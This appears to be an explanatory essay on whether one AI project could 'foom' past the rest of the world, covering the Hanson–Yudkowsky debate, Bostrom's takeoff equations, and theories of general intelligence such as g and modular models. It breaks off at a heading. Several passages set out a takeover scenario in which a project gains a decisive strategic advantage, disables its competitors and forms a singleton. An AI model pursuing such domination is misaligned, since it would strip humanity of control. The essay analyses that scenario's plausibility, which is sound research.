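# Is general intelligence a collection of mental modules, and could one AI project out-innovate the world?

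## The argument and the debate it comes from

A *local explosion*, informally called "foom", is a hypothetical event in which one AI project quickly goes from a tiny share of the world's capability to more than all the rest combined. A *project* here is one organisation, or one system and its team, that develops AI under single control. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long doubted that a local explosion is likely, and he explained why in a 2014 blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom". He was replying to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed what might follow once machines match human intelligence. Hanson had looked through a few dozen reviews of the book and found only two that mentioned the difficulty he saw, so he framed the post as a request for someone to tell him what he was missing.

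He objected that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks. Because brains and computers do those tasks by combining many specialised parts, he saw no single part that a small team could improve to raise intelligence as a whole.

The dispute affects when people should start work on the dangers of AI. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agreed that if AI arrives all at once in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, the work has to begin early, because people can only act beforehand and nobody knows the date. But he disputed that scenario, and thought that people could otherwise wait until they had concrete systems to study.

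### From Good to foom

The root idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument concerns speed and leaves open whether the explosion happens inside one laboratory or across a whole economy.

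Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it could happen inside one system. In late 2008 he and Hanson, who then shared a blog, debated the question in a long series of posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second debate, which they held in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

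Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering this plan, and asked what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance.

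The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving tool set, and he then led a skilled team that spent years on tools for making better tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But they displaced hardly anybody, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. Hanson argued in Hanson and Yudkowsky that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He did not blame the team's failure on a shortage of key insights, and thought a glimpse of modern software would probably have made little difference.

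Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, such as whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, how much information leaks, and how much earlier wins help with later ones. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. They also disagreed about whether AIs would share their improvements with one another. Six years later, Hanson said his problem with Bostrom's book was the same one he had always had with Yudkowsky's view.

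### Bostrom's trajectory

Bostrom plotted the capability of the most advanced AI system over time and compared it with fixed levels. The *human baseline* is the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The takeoff begins when the system reaches this level. The *civilization baseline* is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which is far above the civilization baseline. Along the way, the system may pass the *crossover*, the point after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's work on it.

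Crossover is hard to reach because most of what goes into a project's work must be its own output. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, illustrated in *Superintelligence 6* how far a project can fall short. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast as the last.

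How steeply the curve rises depends on two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom put them into one schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The optimization power comes from the system itself, the project's staff, and any work in the rest of the world that helps the system. At the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined, and from then on each gain in its ability adds noticeably to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant at k and the system supplies all the effort, then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence I grows exponentially.

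Bostrom also worked through a more dramatic case, in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's ability, I. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, so dI/dt = cI. He assumed that ability doubles every 18 months during this period, roughly the pace of Moore's law with software advances added. At the crossover the system adds its own effort, also I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling then takes only 7.5 months, and the system's capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. The formula reaches infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene first. He meant the numbers to illustrate what strong feedback can do.

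Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low just as a machine reaches human level, partly because much human knowledge is already available for it to use. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A participant in Grace's reading group wondered why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Bostrom also argued that once the software works, its owners can buy more computers and run more copies.

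Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he could not rule out a slow one.

The speed of an AI takeoff affects how many projects are likely to win. Bostrom estimated the gap between the leading country and its nearest follower for six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The gaps ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about sixty months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If rival AI projects are a few months or years apart, a fast takeoff in one will be over before the next one starts, whereas a slow takeoff will probably involve several projects at once. A moderate takeoff could go either way, depending partly on when the crossover comes.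 Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months before its rival will then finish three months before the rival reaches its crossover.

A project that far ahead would have what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It could use the lead to disable its competitors and form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He judged this the likely outcome unless the projects began collaborating extensively before the takeoff.

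Both baselines in Bostrom's diagram are flat because he fixed them at their 2014 values to have something steady to measure against. The aids of a representative adult include all the software on sale, so Hanson inferred from the flat lines that the project must be keeping its innovations to itself while everyone else's tools hardly improved. That inference goes too far, but it does point to a gap in the argument. A system that passes the civilization baseline has matched the humanity of 2014, but it would have to overpower a later humanity, with whatever tools people have by then. Grace made a related point in the next instalment of her reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). She noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast.

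Hanson later added a note to his post complaining that Bostrom assumes foom without arguing for it. The complaint is unfair about speed, to which Bostrom devotes a chapter. It is fairer about why the explosion would be local, because Bostrom's case for that rests largely on past gaps between rival projects and on the burst of growth after the crossover.

### Hanson's argument in five premises

A *module* is a part of a mind or program that does a specific job and that its makers, or evolution, can improve with little change to the other parts. Standard examples are the neural machinery that turns a flat pattern of light on the retina into a scene of solid objects, and a library routine that many programs call. *Architecture* is the overall design that determines how a system's parts are arranged and how it learns. *Content* is the knowledge, skills and details that the system has accumulated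 within its architecture. Bostrom uses "architecture" and "content" in much the same way and concedes that the border between them is very blurry for many systems.

Hanson did not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. **Intelligence is a task average.** The word means ability at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Hanson weighs the tasks by economic value when he compares people with machines, and on that count he found in 2014 that humans still did most of the mental work worth doing.

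2. **Most mental tasks require many modules, so a broadly able system needs thousands of good ones.** Evolution has packed the human brain with useful modules and honed them well. Programmers have spent some seventy years building up software libraries, slowly. Hanson thinks that the joint use of modules is also enough to explain why some people are smarter than others across the board.

3. **No architecture or theory improves most of those modules at once.** Such a change would be a *general improvement*, one that raises performance on most tasks together. Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years, up to the mid-1990s, and had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference when the alternatives were also reasonable. In most big systems, he wrote, it matters far more to get a lot of detail right, a claim he soon took up again under the heading of irreducible detail. Nor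 did he expect much from a new theory of intelligence or of innovation. To become much better at learning, a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

4. **A project that is much better at innovation therefore needs more improvement than it can produce.** Innovating across many fields is itself a broad ability, and it draws on thousands of modules. A far better innovator needs far better versions of that many parts. Hanson took the size of the project from Bostrom's own comparisons, the programmes that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets, and judged the job much too large for an effort on that scale.

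5. **The rest of the world innovates too, and feedback helps it as well.** Better software makes it easier to write more software, but it does so outside the project almost as much as inside. Teams that find an improvement usually sell access to it. That pays for their next project and lets others build on the result. A project that seals itself off denies its gains to others and gives up the revenue it could have used to grow.

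The last premise is about relative speed. Good's reasoning concerns how fast machines could improve once they design machines, but a takeover requires one project to improve faster than everyone else combined, starting from almost nothing. Hanson asked what could give one small team such a huge advantage when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can.

He thought it implausible that a single software project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could grow within weeks from a system that one person with the usual tools can normally beat into one that takes over the world. But he accepted that machines would outperform people at more and more kinds of mental task, and eventually at nearly all of them. He also accepted that smarter machines might greatly raise the growth rate of the world economy, which in 2014 took about fifteen years to double, and that the growth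 might be uneven. His view is compatible with a world in which AI does most of the work and output doubles every few months, so long as many firms and countries take part. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that he had never given the sudden takeover zero probability, but thought that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its likelihood.

Near the end of the post, Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who knows that a thing called "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who invents an industry, forges it, and waves it about in the town square while everyone bows down. The picture is silly because industry is spread across thousands of places, needs thousands of people to run it, and took thousands of inventions to make. Hanson thinks that imagining a superintelligence built in one laboratory is the same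 kind of mistake.

He restated the case two years later in his book *Age of Em*, and *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduced the passage. In this slightly broader scenario, the small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world at some combination of innovation and theft, and take over within days to months. Hanson thinks believers in foom must suppose that a very powerful set of architectural innovations remains undiscovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He gave fifteen reasons against this in a single sentence. Muehlhauser, who counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the local explosion, agreed with a reader that the works cited in the passage make a weaker case than its blunt assertions suggest.

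Hanson does allow one exception, the whole brain emulation, or "em". Engineers would make an em by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running the resulting model on a computer. An em that almost works is not very useful, so the last step to a working one could bring a large gain all at once, and Hanson could at least see a plausible story of sudden advance there. The number of modules is no obstacle, since the engineers would be copying intelligence that evolution had already produced rather than inventing it piece by piece. Hanson set ems aside in the 2014 post and discussed only software that people write. Bostrom thought it fairly likely that such software would arrive before ems, whereas Hanson's *Age of Em* is based on the opposite expectation.

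## Intelligence defined as an average over many tasks

Hanson's first premise, that intelligence is an average over many mental tasks, amounts to a weighted sum. Let sᵢ be a system's score on task i, from 0 to 100, and let wᵢ be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

Intelligence = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Theorists who study intelligence mathematically use the same form. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a "weighted intelligence measure" as any sum of an agent's performances in different environments, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. The formula doesn't specify which tasks to include or how much each one counts, and those choices can greatly change a system's score and sometimes its rank.

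### Choosing the weights

Hanson weights tasks by economic value, which suits his question because a project that outgrows the rest of the world must be good at work that matters to the world. But these weights change with prices. Arithmetic once employed rooms full of clerks and now costs almost nothing, so a machine's skill at it adds little to an average weighted by current prices. If machines mastered one task after another and the price of each fell, people would still seem to be doing most of the valuable mental work.

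Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent whatever, and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment in their sense is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a game of guessing how coins will land. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

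Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

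Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight so that agents that prefer the simplest explanation of their observations would do well on average. On this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess carries a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

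These weights look more objective than Hanson's, but they have oddities too. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable choice. But a shift of just 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

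AIXI is a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, which Hutter helped to invent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any computable way of behaving arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts most of the weight on an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as the agent departs from a chosen course of behaviour. Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no agreed way to pick a natural one, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

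Equal weights are the simplest choice when the list of tasks is finite. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human test scores, and made each domain worth 10 per cent of the total. They then adapted tests designed for people and applied them to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The table gives each domain score as a percentage.

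| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **27** | **57** |

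Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures are more useful for seeing how weights work than for judging current AI. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics get 25 per cent of the weight each, and the other seven domains share the rest, GPT-5 scores about 83 per cent. If long-term memory storage gets half the weight instead, because an assistant that forgets everything overnight is not much use, the same model scores about 32 per cent.

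Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights and the rule for combining them among the choices that the psychological theory leaves to whoever applies it. Choosing which abilities to include also sets weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities and that the AGI definition drops six, most of them sensory or physical. In effect, the definition gives touch and smell a weight of zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, so a program with no body could score at most 50 per cent, even if its cognitive abilities were perfect.

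The number of tasks can also affect how much people appear to differ in intelligence. Blair Fix (2020), in *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist*, compared the computers that first beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus at chess. The one that beat Kasparov examined about 10,000 times as many positions per second. Kasparov was not 10,000 times as intelligent as Dreyfus, and his advantage would shrink as the comparison included more tasks. Fix simulated a population whose abilities at different tasks were unrelated, and found that differences between people almost vanished as he averaged over more tasks, because strengths and weaknesses cancelled out. He pointed out that real abilities are correlated, so the true effect is weaker.

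Defining intelligence as an average over many tasks gives Hanson some support. Excelling at one task hardly changes a broad average, so a project far ahead on the average has to be ahead on a large share of the tasks. That takes a great many improvements if abilities improve separately, but it may take only a few if one change can raise many abilities together.

### Averages and weak points

Even with agreed weights, an average can be a poor guide to what a system can get done. Suppose system A succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of four tasks but only 10 per cent of the time at a fifth, while system B succeeds 70 per cent of the time at all five. A has the higher average, 74 per cent against 70. But if a job requires all five tasks in a row and failures are independent, the chance of finishing it is the product of the five success rates, which is about 7 per cent for A (0.9⁴ × 0.1)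 and about 17 per cent for B (0.7⁵). Even if failures are not independent, A can finish at most 10 per cent of such jobs, because it succeeds at the fifth task only 10 per cent of the time.

A's makers could likewise raise its average to 82 in either of two ways. Perfecting its performance on the four strong tasks would let A finish 10 per cent of the jobs, while raising the weak task from 10 to 50 per cent would let it finish about 33 per cent.

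Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. An AI that scored 90 per cent overall and zero on long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile and not only the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, preferred to change the way the scores are combined. He used the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

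When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which puts B ahead of A by 70 to 58. Fourati averaged the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58 per cent (he used domain scores that average one point more than those in the table) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

Those exact figures are not very reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's result depends partly on the number he chose. He also noted that 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. His general point holds without these figures. The ordinary average assumes that strength in one ability makes up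 for weakness in another, which is not true in many jobs.

If broad innovation requires competence at many tasks, a project has to get all of them right, much as Hanson argues. But if a system is already good at all but one of them, fixing that one can bring a sudden gain across many jobs. Raising A's success rate on its weak task to 90 per cent increases its success rate on the five-part job from 7 to 59 per cent. Hanson already accepts similar reasoning about the last step to a working brain emulation, so he needs a reason to think ordinary software has no such step.

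One possible reason is that people seldom use a system on its own. A could hand its weak task to a person or another program that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and reach 59 per cent at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe existing workarounds, such as giving a model with no lasting memory a very long text to work from. They consider them costly and brittle, but where such workarounds exist, users get part of the gain early and the final repair adds less.

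### Skill and the ability to learn it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet thought it was a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. Developers who know in advance which task a test contains can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or by training on huge amounts of data. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knows at the start, how much experience it gets, and how far the new tasks are from the old. He saw skill as only the product of intelligence. If two programs both score 90 per cent on every test, one after a hundred examples of each task and the other after a million, their task averages are equal, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

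Universal intelligence already takes some account of learning speed. Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows, and in their formula a slow learner misses out on reward. Chollet disagreed with them about scope. The No Free Lunch theorem states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can only be good for some problems at the expense of others. People, for example, navigate well in two dimensions and less well in three, and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet concluded that no absolute scale of intelligence exists, and that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". He therefore also has to decide what counts, but he does so by choosing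 a range of tasks, while the others choose weights.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

But in a debate about runaway innovation, Chollet's definition has an advantage over Hanson's. Innovation means doing things that nobody has done before, and an average over known tasks cannot include them. Chollet's definition also suggests one thing to improve, the ability to learn. Hanson answers that there are hundreds of specific kinds of learning, and Chollet's own view partly supports him. Chollet thinks people learn efficiently because they are born with particular assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, each useful for some kinds of problem and not others. But he also thinks people are born with broader assumptions about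 how to learn, such as that events have causes. Improving those broader assumptions might help with almost everything.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, however the tasks are weighted, because general intelligence varies along so many dimensions. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They imagine somebody who builds a Model X by listing every type of mental task, assigning weights, and adding a penalty for serious incompetence. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

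Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a *strange intelligence*, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects reliably and then make a mistake no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows only a blind spot, though it might show that the classifier is far below human level if intelligence were a single quantity. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool them, and they cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The same reasoning applies to successes. A high IQ score is evidence of a person's other abilities because abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a machine.

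This complicates Bostrom's account, which uses a single line for capability in its takeoff diagram and a single quantity I in its equation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligences have no linear order, intelligence cannot grow exponentially. A system with uneven abilities might pass human level in mathematics years before it does in managing a building site, so when it reaches the human baseline will depend on how the tasks are weighted.

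But their argument does not make every comparison arbitrary. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no set of weights over those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it would outscore humans under almost any weighting. Weights matter when each side is better at some tasks, so they are important in the middle of Bostrom's curve and much less important at its far end.

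Hanson's argument doesn't need a universal scale either. Economic value is a sensible unit for judging whether a local explosion is likely, even if it is a poor one for comparing people with octopuses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably agree with him that "general intelligence" names a collection of abilities, but they add that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that those abilities are weakly correlated, and that only evidence can settle how strongly they are correlated.

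### Performance and its causes

The most serious objection to the premise is that an average measures how well a system performs, not why. Two systems could have identical scores on each of a thousand tasks even if one consists of a thousand separate programs and the other applies a single learning method to a thousand sets of data. Their averages would be equal however the tasks were weighted. Yet a better learning method would raise all the second system's scores together, while the owner of the first would have to improve its programs one by one. Legg and Hutter remark that their definition places no limits on the agent's internal workings, and the same is true of Hanson's.

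Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which depends on many parts working together. Horsepower measures output, as an average over tasks does. But adding a single part, such as a turbocharger, can still raise an engine's horsepower.

Hanson's 2014 post concludes that there is no one place to improve intelligence. This seems to follow from his definition of intelligence because he changes the definition during the post. Near the start, he defines intelligence as an average over many tasks. Near the end, he defines it as being better at many mental tasks "by using many good mental modules". His conclusion depends on the added phrase, which is not part of the meaning of "intelligence" but a claim about how brains and computers work that might be true or false.

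Hanson had made a different argument in June 2011, in a blog post called "The Betterness Explosion". All sorts of things can be better or worse, but hardly anyone expects to find a general theory of betterness and use it to improve them all. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same. He wrote in the comments that theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power.

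One commenter replied that the comparison was unfair. What makes a better cup of tea has nothing to do with what makes a better car, the commenter argued, so a general mechanism of betterness is hardly even an idea. But some mechanisms might well support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and improving those could raise performance on all kinds of tasks. Another commenter thought nobody would need a theory. Once a brain-like pattern was running on a computer, engineers could add some neurons and see whether it ran mazes better, or copy the part that handles hearing and connect it to another stream of data. Most of these changes, however, improve particular parts, which is how Hanson expects progress to happen.

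The comparison shows that the single word "intelligence" need not refer to a single thing that can be increased, but it does not show that no such thing exists. Good tea and good cars have no mechanism in common, whereas all of a person's mental tasks run on one brain, and all of a program's tasks can run on one computer. Hanson thinks that hardware advances drive most software innovation, so he already accepts that one cause can improve performance at many tasks at once. This is consistent with his view of local explosions, because rival projects can buy faster computers too. But it does mean that a change in one place can raise intelligence even if intelligence is an average over many tasks.

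## What correlated abilities show about a common cause

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at picturing how an object would look from behind, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have confirmed it. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

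A common factor would appear in people's abilities even if their mental modules varied independently. Hanson pointed this out in a parenthesis in his 2014 post, and psychologists have known it for about a century. So the tendency of a person's abilities to be high or low together doesn't prove that they have a common cause. The pattern seems to count against Hanson's view because, if there were such a cause, improving it would raise all the abilities.

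### Spearman's g

Spearman thought that two things determine a test score:

score on test i = aᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is the person's level on a general factor that affects every test, and sᵢ is everything that affects only test i, including luck. The *loading* aᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g. If g and the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

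The *g factor* is a statistical summary of these positive correlations. According to Kovacs and Conway, it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance between people in their scores on a large and diverse set of tests. Later psychologists added narrower factors, because vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. They still needed a general factor to explain why the narrower factors correlate with each other.

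Whenever all the correlations in a table of test scores are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding g therefore adds nothing to the fact that the correlations are positive, and it doesn't explain why they are. Spearman believed that g was a real cause inside the mind, but the mathematics does not require this.

### Thomson's independent modules

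The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued for decades, starting with dice experiments in 1916, that Spearman's results could be explained without a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Hanson's modules can take the place of the bonds in this account.

Suppose there are N modules. Each varies from person to person by the same amount, with a variance of 1, and having a good version of one module tells you nothing about the others. A test picks k modules at random and adds up their contributions, so its variance is k. A second test does the same. Each of its k modules has a chance of k/N of being in the first test too, so the two tests share k²/N modules on average. Only the shared modules make the scores vary together, so the covariance is also k²/N, and

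expected correlation = (k²/N) / k = k/N

If there are 1,000 modules and each test uses 300 of them, two tests share about 90 and correlate at about 0.3. By chance, some pairs overlap more than others, but most correlations fall between about 0.26 and 0.34.

Suppose people take ten such tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Here the best weights are equal, and the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37 per cent, of the variance. The other nine explain 7 per cent each. A psychologist would report a clear general factor in these people, although no common cause makes all parts of their minds better or worse.

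Tests can also use different numbers of modules. If one test uses a fraction p₁ of them and another uses p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). Spearman's model gives the same pattern, with √p as the loading, as Tredoux (2025) points out in a history of the dispute. Spearman checked for a single general factor by testing whether certain products of correlations were equal, and the correlations produced by Thomson's modules also pass this check on average.

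Shared modules can explain 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in ten equal tests only if each test uses between 33 and 44 per cent of all the modules in the mind. That fits Hanson's statement that most mental tasks need many modules. It fits less well with the idea that each module has a narrow job, because it is hard to see why a vocabulary test would need a third of all modules.

Tredoux similarly objects that Thomson assumed what he claimed to explain away, because a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. For Hanson's purposes, though, it matters a great deal whether general ability comes in one piece or a thousand. In the example above, improving one module by one standard deviation (its typical spread between people) raises the tests that use it by only 0.06 of a standard deviation and doesn't affect the other 70 per cent. Raising the average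 test by a full standard deviation, equivalent to 15 IQ points, takes an improvement of one standard deviation each in about 58 modules, and the person would still be well within the human range.

Tredoux also complains that the model doesn't account for coordination. Hard problems have steps that depend on earlier steps, so something has to divide up the work, keep the modules from all working on the same part, and combine the results. If one mechanism did this for every task, it would be a single place to improve intelligence, which Hanson doubts exists.

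### Mutualism and process overlap

Thomson's model is not the only way to get g without a general ability. In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that help each other grow. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out this *mutualism* model beside its rivals. A child's growing vocabulary helps with reasoning, for example, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. Each ability xᵢ grows according to

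dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over the other abilities j

The first term makes the ability grow at a rate set by aᵢ and level off at a limit Kᵢ, which depends on genes and environment. The second term adds the help it gets from the other abilities, with strengths Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ. The limits are unrelated to one another, but the abilities end up correlated because a higher limit for one ability also raises the others.

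Weak links between abilities are enough to produce a general factor like g. If twenty abilities have equally variable limits and every M is 0.04, the final abilities correlate at about 0.47, and the first component explains about 50 per cent of the variance, as g often does in people. Raising one ability's limit by a point raises that ability by 1.12 points and each of the others by 0.16, for a total of 4.2 points. This resembles Hanson's imaginary UberTool company, whose tools all improve one another. But the gains here level off, and they would grow without bound only if the links were at least 0.053. Van der Maas and colleagues note that practice at one mental skill usually transfers weakly, and mostly to related skills, which fits a model with weak links.

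Kovacs and Conway's theory is closer to Thomson's, but it distinguishes two kinds of processes. In *process overlap theory*, each test item needs some processes that are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some *executive processes*, which keep a goal in mind, update information and suppress distractions. In one of their examples, people must choose the number that comes after 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people immediately think of 16 and have to suppress it before they can find another rule (the gaps grow by two, so the answer is 14). A puzzle made of shapes may need the same self-control. Because executive processes are used so widely, they make scores on very different tests go up and down together.

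Thomson added up the contributions of his modules, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain but multiply across domains:

chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the executive demands × chance of meeting the verbal demands × …

Weak executive processes limit a person's score however good their verbal skills are, just as a low chance of success at one task limits the chance of completing a job that requires several tasks in a row. Some evidence supports giving executive processes this special role. Very simple mental tasks rarely correlate with IQ above 0.3, whereas tests of working memory, which rely heavily on executive processes, can reach 0.8.

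Process overlap theory rejects a single general ability, but it does not fully support Hanson's argument either. It proposes that a handful of executive processes limit performance on most tasks. Those processes would be a good target for anyone who wanted to improve the whole system, unlike any of the thousand equal modules in Thomson's model.

Test scores alone cannot settle which account is right. Thomson's model had fallen out of favour before Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn updated it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed how to fit the model to data and found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two imply radically different things about the brain. Mutualism with equal links also predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal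 loadings.

### The study Hanson cites

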